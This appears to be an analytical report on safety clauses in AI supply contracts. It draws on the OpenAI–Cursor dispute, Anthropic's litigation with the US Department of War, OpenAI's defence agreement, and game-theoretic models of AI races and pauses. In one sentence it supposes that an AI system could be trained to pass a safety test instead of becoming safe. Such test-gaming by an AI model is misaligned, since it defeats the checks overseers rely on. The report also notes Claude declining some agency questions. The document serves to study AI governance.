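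At the Astra launch, Brockman also welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said that, in his personal view, OpenAI had reached AGI. By then the claim cost Microsoft nothing, but under the October terms investors would have had to ask whether he was preparing to end the revenue payments. A safety trigger would create a similar problem whenever a party gained or lost money by announcing a finding. A developer that expected a finding to lead to a suspension would have reason to describe its test results cautiously.

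### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor, a popular coding tool, shows how a supplier can use a right to stop supplying its models that does not depend on a safety condition. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end the contract that let Cursor offer OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

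OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident the new owner, SpaceX, would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. According to Techzine, Musk's admission concerned xAI's use of OpenAI data to train its own models. OpenAI added that its forthcoming Astra model gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its technology.

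OpenAI did not have to prove any of this. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and nobody disputed that Cursor had a new owner. The proposed shutoff fell exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the contract may have set a 90-day limit, though OpenAI has not published the clause. Such a right has some value for safety, because a supplier that has vetted one customer may find itself dealing with another. But if SpaceX had misused the models a year later, after the time limit had passed, OpenAI would have needed a different right.

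Under the notice, Cursor could keep using OpenAI's existing models until November, which OpenAI described as the maximum notice its contract provided, but would get no future models, including Astra. OpenAI could therefore withhold its most capable model from a customer it distrusted without waiting for the contract to end. A safety condition could likewise let a developer withhold new models immediately while allowing more time for those already in use.

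However, the cutoff offered incomplete protection against dangerous use. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, points out that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts. This gap makes sense if OpenAI distrusted SpaceX and was not particularly worried about the developers, but it also fits a commercial motive. IDC argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI may have had both motives, and the right it used did not require it to separate them.

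OpenAI did not carry out the shutoff. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026). *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. The tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two teams had made it possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

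송 (2026), in the Korean report *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회…GPT-6 아스트라·솔 6.2 계속 쓴다*, reports that SpaceX kept its access on condition of stronger defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The success rate of attempts to extract a model's reasoning reportedly fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. No other account confirms this, but it fits OpenAI's complaint about xAI. These defences mainly protect OpenAI's commercial position, but they could also help with safety, because a distilled model may pick up the original's skills without its safeguards.

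OpenAI went from a notice of termination to a new contract with better protections in about three months. Whether that was hold-up depends partly on how easily SpaceX could have done without OpenAI's models. SpaceX had its own Grok models, and Grok Build supports models from other suppliers, so it was less exposed than a small customer whose product relies on a single model. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX might hope to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI.

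## What did the US defence contracts of 2026 show about disputed conditions?

The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, has powers over its suppliers that no company has. In early 2026 it rejected two limits that Anthropic placed on the use of Claude. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the government stopped buying from the company and tried to stop other firms from dealing with it. The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued and both sides had to submit evidence to the courts.

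### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into its work. The agreement is not public, but *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the disputed terms. Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for the department, which could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept two prohibitions throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare.

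Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Once it had delivered a model for use on the department's systems, it could not alter the model or shut it down. It also could not read the prompts, so it might never have found out if the department had ignored the limits. A licensor that has handed over a model's weights is in much the same position. The blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) describes stronger safeguards, including filters that could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. However, it relies partly on private sources, and the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence in court.

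In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

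On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a provision permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The two sides may have been close to agreement. According to thezvi, they had probably found acceptable wording on weapons, but the talks stalled over whether the department could analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. This is more plausible because the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email on 4 March, after the government had already begun to punish Anthropic.

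### The ultimatum and the order to stop

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats conflict, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

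Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain-risk designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The department formalised the designation on 3 March under two statutes.

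More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the most it could have earned from the $200 million agreement. Anthropic made this estimate as a litigant, and a court suspended the measures within a month. Still, a supplier that weighed only the contract's value against the importance of its limits would have badly underestimated its risk.

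### Who should decide?

The department argues that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to use force, within the law, and that a supplier should not add a second set of rules. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law requires. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), saying that the judge in the California case gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

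Anthropic accepts that the department makes military decisions. It argues that a company may decide what it sells and for which uses, particularly when it knows how its product fails. It said that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it was willing to lose the contract. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic later told the appeals court that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the department's demands.

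Both sides accept that a supplier can withdraw, but they disagree about whether it can stay and keep its limits. The department's argument is strongest against exceptions that need a phone call, because a commander cannot plan around an answer that hasn't been given. It is weaker against a limit fixed in advance, since the department can use another supplier for the excluded work. Anthropic's argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic can test how often Claude makes mistakes, but whether existing law protects Americans' privacy well enough is partly a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority.

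### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California over one statute and in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., over the other. It won the California case and has so far lost the one in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that it is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to ban commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department also stopped arguing that Anthropic could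 interfere with a deployed model, and relied instead on the risk that it could tamper with a future version.

Her ruling does not protect the use limits themselves. The department can still choose another supplier and can lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), refers to "any person", while the first refers to an adversary. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

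The two courts drew different conclusions from the same events. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents. In one, researchers at an agency put questions to Claude that it would not answer. In the other, Anthropic reportedly told the government that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had found neither incident persuasive. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a question about the operation, and Amodei had then confirmed that the company had no objection.

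The Washington ruling is the more worrying of the two for anyone drafting a safety condition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reads it as letting the government use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. On that reading, the government can exclude a supplier for the restriction itself, even if the supplier negotiates politely. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent here too.

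The designation under FASCSA remains in force, while the California court has permanently blocked the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

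### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. It had begun negotiating only two days earlier, according to thezvi. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI claims the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

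The table compares Anthropic's terms, as the California court described them, with OpenAI's account of its own terms, including language added on 2 March. OpenAI has published only part of its contract.

| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses within a tailored policy | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
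| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Supplier's view of use | No direct view | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own classifiers and security-cleared staff |
| Technical means of stopping a use | None | Safeguards that OpenAI controls |

The limits in OpenAI's contract are weaker than the company's three stated rules. Its rule on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract forbids using the AI to direct weapons independently only where law or policy already requires human control. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue that this adds little to the general permission for lawful uses, particularly since the department writes its own policy.

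OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the department must therefore keep to the current standards even if it later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld reject this reading. The contract cites the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but they think it only describes the directive's requirements without turning them into promises. They also argue that courts judge whether a use is lawful by the law in force when it happens. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that contracts requiring savings banks to comply with "all applicable" laws included laws passed later. Parties can write an explicit clause freezing the law at the date of signing, but the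 published text contains none, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government.

Part of Howard and Versweyveld's argument proves less than they suggest. They rely on a 1911 case about a railroad that had given a couple free lifetime passes. Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court ruled that the couple could no longer enforce the agreement. But that ban made it illegal to keep the promise. OpenAI is worried that the government will relax its rules on autonomous weapons, and the department could then still lawfully honour a stricter promise, if it had made one. A clause forbidding a use "whether or not the law permits it" might therefore give OpenAI at least a claim for breach. The published weapons clause doesn't say this, so on the wording Howard and Versweyveld's argument is the stronger one, though the unpublished parts of the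 contract could change that.

The language added in March offers more protection against surveillance. It bars deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, and OpenAI says the department's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, called this an improvement if both sides act in good faith. But he said a determined government lawyer might argue that searching lawfully bought data doesn't count as "surveillance", which has a narrow technical meaning in intelligence law.

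OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms, "as with any contract". This right applies only if those terms are breached, so if the department changed its policy and then used the model in a way the new policy allowed, OpenAI might have no grounds to terminate for cause.

OpenAI's control over its safeguards probably protects its rules better than the contract language does. OpenAI can see at least some requests to the model, update its classifiers and block a request without first proving a breach. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud service rules out. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks this makes little difference because the model would run in the cloud anyway.

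It is unclear from the published text whether OpenAI may block a request that the department considers lawful. The company claims "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the contract permits all lawful purposes. The Washington ruling adds a further difficulty, because if Claude's refusals at one agency helped to make Anthropic a supply chain risk, a supplier that can change its filters at any time might seem riskier still. The department evidently accepted the arrangement, but it could change its view after OpenAI first blocks an important request.

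### Limits on use and conditions on safety

Neither company's limits are safety conditions in the strict sense, because they are triggered by how the customer uses the model rather than by a fact about the model, such as a failed test.

Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare could fairly easily become a mutual safety condition, because the company's objection was that Claude was not reliable enough. The contract could forbid the use until an agreed tester found that the model made fewer than a stated number of errors in realistic trials. Both sides might prefer this to a permanent ban, since the department would have a way to get the use it wanted and Anthropic would have evidence that the risk had fallen. OpenAI's contract already mentions testing in realistic environments before deployment, but only in describing the department's directive, which the department can rewrite.

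The surveillance limit would not work this way, because no test score could settle the disagreement over it. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about people under surveillance, but it would also make mass surveillance more effective, which is much of what Anthropic feared.

Customers are also likely to react differently to limits on use than to conditions on the model's safety. Limits on use restrict the customer, and Hegseth treated Anthropic's as an attempt to seize a veto over military operations. A safety condition concerns the quality of the product, which armed forces already test before they buy. A commander would still worry if the supplier could act on the condition during an operation, so the parties would need to agree on notice and a substitute.

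### When a government overrides the contract

A government can also stop the supply of a model even when neither party wants it to. In June 2026, export restrictions led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers, including any that had kept to every term of their contracts. A contractual right to continued supply would have been little help because, as in the railroad case, a party generally cannot enforce a promise that the law now forbids the other to keep.

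The FASCSA designation also reaches contracts between private companies. A defence contractor must remove Claude from covered work if a government contracting officer directs this in writing, even if the contractor and Anthropic are both happy with the arrangement. Contractors who rely on Anthropic's models had no part in the argument over the use limits, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that they face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins its challenge.

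A government may also try to force a supplier to continue. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have overridden Anthropic's refusal, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. If Anthropic had discovered a serious fault in Claude that spring, it would have had to weigh those threats before withdrawing the model, even if its contract allowed it to withdraw.

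Contract terms cannot prevent any of this, but they can settle in advance who bears the loss. A model licence could generally stop fees during a suspension ordered by a regulator, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does. It could also require the supplier to help the customer move to a substitute where the law allows. Losses outside the contract are harder to deal with. The department could threaten Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to thousands of companies that never signed the agreement, and no clause in a $200 million contract would have made the government pay for those lost sales.

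## When does a safety condition leave both parties better off?

A safety condition leaves both parties better off when each expects the harm it prevents to outweigh the business it interrupts. If only one party gains, it may be able to pay the other to agree. But neither party has to count harm to people outside the contract, so a condition can suit both and still be much too weak to protect the public.

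### What the parties gain

The most obvious gain is avoiding harm and the lawsuits that follow it. Anthropic has told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A provider that only rents out machines is a less likely defendant, but it could lose rent if an accident badly damaged its tenant's business. An accident could also hurt competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. SpaceX trains its own models, so an accident with Claude could harm its business even if nobody blamed its data centre.

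Insurance would probably cover only a small part of these losses. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that insurers had refused to cover AI risks comprehensively and that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion, about five times that amount, to settle a copyright case unrelated to safety. According to EconoFact, it was the largest copyright settlement in history.

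Because little insurance for AI risk is available, a developer has a second reason to accept a safety condition: it shows insurers and customers that the developer will stop if something goes wrong. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, writes that insurers are adding sweeping AI exclusions when companies renew their cyber, professional liability and general liability policies. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusion regimes. They found that insurers expressly cover some losses and exclude others, while cover for a third group is unclear because older policies never mention AI. The OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should demand good risk management instead of excluding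 AI altogether. A developer that could show an insurer a binding duty to stop might then get cover that its competitors could not, though whether insurers would reward such a clause is unknown.

Signals of this kind are credible because a developer that expects to fail its safety tests will hesitate to sign a clause that cuts off its compute if it does, whereas any developer can announce that it takes testing seriously. Secrecy weakens the signal because most customers, unlike an insurer, cannot ask to see the contract in confidence. To reassure them, the parties would have to publish at least the safety clause.

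A safety condition can also assure each party that the other will not cut corners on safety. This matters most when both are developers, as SpaceX and Anthropic are. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets Anthropic as willing to slow its development only together with the rest of the industry.

There is some experimental evidence that people reason this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where each repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice earned the player more immediately and moved them forward one and a half steps instead of one. It also raised their chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected safer play where the risk was higher, but found no significant difference between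 the 60% and 90% groups. The opponent's last move predicted choices better than the maximum risk did, with participants more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead.

This evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and the participants were people playing a short game, not executives. But if companies behave similarly, showing a developer that its competitor is being careful may change its behaviour more than telling it how dangerous its work is.

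### What stopping costs

A suspension costs the parties the value of the service lost while it lasts. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, so a two-week suspension would leave about $1.4 billion of capacity idle unless SpaceX found another tenant. Anthropic would also lose part of its sales, which were $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $183 million a day.

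A suspension triggered by a false alarm costs as much as a justified one of the same length, but it prevents no harm. No test of a frontier model is perfect, so the parties have to expect some false alarms. These make up a larger share of all alarms when dangerous models are rare, because almost every model tested is then safe.

### A simple model

The following model weighs these gains and costs. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. For each party:

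> gain = p·s·(L − S) − (1 − p)·f·S

Here p is the chance that the AI model is dangerous, s is the chance that the test flags a dangerous model, and f is the chance that it flags a safe one. L is the party's loss if dangerous use continues, and S is its loss from stopping.

With probability p·s, the test catches a real danger, and the party loses S instead of L. With probability (1 − p)·f, the test raises a false alarm, and the party loses S when there was no danger. If the test misses a danger, the party loses L with or without the condition, so the formula omits that case.

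Suppose p is 0.05 and s is 0.8. The developer would lose more than the provider from either an accident or a suspension.

| | Developer | Provider | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if dangerous use continues (L) | 100 | 15 | 115 |
| Cost of stopping (S) | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Gain when f = 0.02 | 3.41 | 0.305 | 3.715 |
| Gain when f = 0.2 | 1.70 | −0.55 | 1.15 |

When the false-alarm rate is 2%, both parties gain and should agree easily. When it is 20%, the provider loses 0.55 and would refuse the condition without compensation. The developer still gains 1.70, so both gain if it pays the provider between 0.55 and 1.70, perhaps through a higher rent. Above a rate of about 28%, the parties together lose more than they gain, so no payment can make the condition worthwhile for both.

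As false alarms become more common, the provider stops benefiting from the condition before the developer does, because it needs stronger evidence of danger before it wants to stop. A party gains from stopping only if the chance of danger is higher than S divided by L, which is 10% for the developer and 33% for the provider. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, about two-thirds of alarms are real, so both would want to stop. With a rate of 20%, only about 17% are real, so the developer would still want to stop but the provider would not.

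A safety condition for a rare danger therefore needs a very reliable test to leave both parties better off. If the chance of danger were 1% instead of 5%, with false alarms still at 2%, the developer would gain 0.52 and the provider would lose 0.02.

Changing who pays for idle machines changes how the parties split the gain, but not the total. Suppose the fees stopped during a suspension, which moved 3 units of cost from the developer to the provider. At the low false-alarm rate, the developer's gain would rise to 3.59 and the provider's would fall to 0.13. The provider would refuse the condition, or ask for a payment, if its own cost of stopping exceeded about 10.2.

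The calculation also suggests that insurers should treat a developer's signature as evidence that it is prepared to stop, but not that its AI model is safe. If the chance of danger were 20%, the developer's gain would be 14.24, more than four times the base figure. A developer with a riskier AI model therefore has more reason to sign, as long as it expects to bear the loss itself.

The model compares the condition with a contract under which dangerous use continues. But a developer can switch off its own AI model without any contract, so part of the 3.41 is already available to it. Besides any relief from fees, the condition adds a commitment that the developer's managers cannot put off when sales are good.

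The model also treats the chance of danger as fixed, but a developer may build better safeguards, or train its AI system to pass the test, if it knows that failing would cut off its compute. The model assumes that both parties use the right honestly, and it leaves out the cost of checking. The provider gains only 0.305 in the base case, so an audit bill larger than that would eliminate its gain.

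Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar conclusion about countries that agree to pause frontier AI. In his model, they can keep cooperating as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

### Harm to outsiders

The most serious omission is harm to people outside the contract. Suppose the dangerous model would also cost them 1,000, for example because criminals used it to shut down hospitals. In the base case, the condition saves these outsiders 40 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000), about ten times what it is worth to the two companies together.

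If the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, the condition costs the companies about 0.28 more than it saves them, so they drop it. This removes protection worth 40 to everybody else.

The same problem affects how likely danger must be before the companies agree to stop. If they count only their own losses, they want to stop when the chance of danger is above 13%, which is their combined cost of stopping divided by their combined loss. If outsiders' losses are included, they should stop at 1.3%. If a test showed a 5% chance of danger, the companies would therefore have good commercial reasons to carry on, even though the public's expected losses would be much larger than the companies' cost of stopping.

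Some outsiders rely on the model for their work or medical care, and a safety condition that suits both companies could interrupt either by suspending the model. The argument above assumes that outsiders lose nothing from a suspension, but its basic point still holds for the worst dangers, because the potential harm is so much larger than the disruption.

Liability law can narrow the gap by making a company pay for the harm it does to others. Some of the gap remains, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and victims often struggle to prove which model harmed them. Shareholders would lose about as much in a disaster that cost ten times what the developer was worth as in one that cost exactly what it was worth. Outsiders also take no part in the negotiation, and they usually can't find out what the companies agreed because most of these contracts are secret.

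### Trading technology for restraint

Three formal models examine something the simple one leaves out, which is how each party responds to what the other does over time.

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states racing towards a transformative AI system, with one in the lead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take to build the system. The winner benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

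The two can agree to a pact instead. The laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both race. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to finish first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader takes risks and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tried.

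Whether the pact works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader and how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If these advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway. If they are worth more and a great deal depends on winning, *The IAEA Solution*'s main finding is that the gap must be neither too small nor too large. In one worked example, the pact survives only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader three or more ahead would rather keep its technology because it has little to fear. If ordinary advances are worth too much, the pact fails whatever the gap.

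If the leader pays the laggard a lump sum to stay out of the race, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows while the laggard stands still, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may never agree. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. However, Stafford and Trager find cases in which only money works.

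Neither side needs perfect information. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and the pact still holds in some cases, such as when the finish is far off or an accident would do a lot of damage. The laggard then gains too little from cheating to make it worthwhile.

Stafford and Trager cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a historical parallel, since it gave states that renounced nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. They also warn that a pact that benefits both members may not go far enough for everyone else. For the most dangerous technologies, they think a total ban on some research might be better for humanity. They add that a pact can also go too far, by delaying a technology that would have done outsiders a lot of good.

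### Voluntary commitments with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race between pairs of developers who may choose whether to bind themselves to act safely. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and moves faster, but if it wins, it may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been most profitable.

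The model divides races into three zones, separated by two thresholds of risk. An unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one but has a probability r of disaster. Two unsafe developers therefore finish v times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r, so the pair does better by being safe when r is above 1 − 1/v. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe development remains dominant until r is above 1 − 1/(3v).

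If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the cutoffs are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, speed is better for the developers as a group. Above 78%, they choose safety without encouragement. In between, they would all do better if all were careful, but most cut corners.

Punishing every unsafe developer helps in the middle zone. But where the risk is low, effective punishment that slows the punisher only a little also suppresses fast development that would have benefited the group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they avoid it by letting each pair decide beforehand whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though the partner loses some of its own speed by doing so. A developer that never committed is free to take risks.

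With this choice available, developers mostly make no commitment and develop fast when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful strategy is to commit and punish partners who cheat. At higher risks, safe development is the most successful strategy without a commitment. The arrangement works less well when punishing does a lot of harm to the punisher, because some developers then commit and cheat.

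Safe developers could also reward each other. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found that punishment can help even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. But rewards never suppressed useful development when the risk was low, so the researchers consider them the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. In a compute contract, a reward might be cheaper or earlier capacity for a developer whose model passes an independent test.

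### Pausing above a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold.

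The firms can race or pace themselves. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind develops at full speed. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level pause if they are moderately above the threshold. Once at the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does.

The outcome depends on three rates. The first is the speed of safety progress, g, measured as a share of full speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the real, changing risk.

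- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level on the threshold won't keep pacing forever.
- When it is between that figure and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.
- When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms would gain if both raced. If the danger is smaller than that, both prefer to race. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its growth while its rival's continues.

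A contract is most useful when the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, each firm's expected profit is 0.40 if both pace from the threshold and about 0.345 if both race. Each would expect to earn 16% more if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. A contract that commits both firms to pace would give them the higher expected profit. Below the lower cutoff, neither firm would want to sign such a contract, and above the upper cutoff, they need it much less.

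If capabilities are already too far above the threshold by the time the firms agree, safety takes so long to catch up that both would rather race. During a pause, existing models remain above the threshold and continue to produce risk, so a contract condition that stopped only the training of new models would leave the current danger in place.

Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. If a rival sees a model only on release, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before the rival responds. If that delay is long enough, firms can't sustain pacing in the middle range of danger, unless the danger is high enough to hold them back anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators report on unreleased models.

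*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, assumes that a firm which stops cannot start again. When disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rival did. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first. A suspension clause at least allows a firm to stop and later restart.

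### Which assumptions fit a contract?

| Assumption | Where it appears | Fit with a contract between two AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| No court enforces the parties' promises | Stafford and Trager; Fudenberg and Koh | Poor, since companies can sue |
| A commitment binds only if both agree, and refusing it brings no penalty | Han and colleagues | Good |
| A party can slow down the one that cheats | Han and colleagues | Good if a provider can suspend compute |
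| The two parties are rivals in AI | All three | Good for SpaceX and Anthropic, poor for CoreWeave and OpenAI |
| A disaster ends both firms' profits | Fudenberg and Koh | Partial, since an accident may hurt one much more |
| In a disaster, only the firm that took the risk loses | Han and colleagues | Partial, since the whole industry may suffer |
| No other developer matters | Stafford and Trager; Fudenberg and Koh | Poor |

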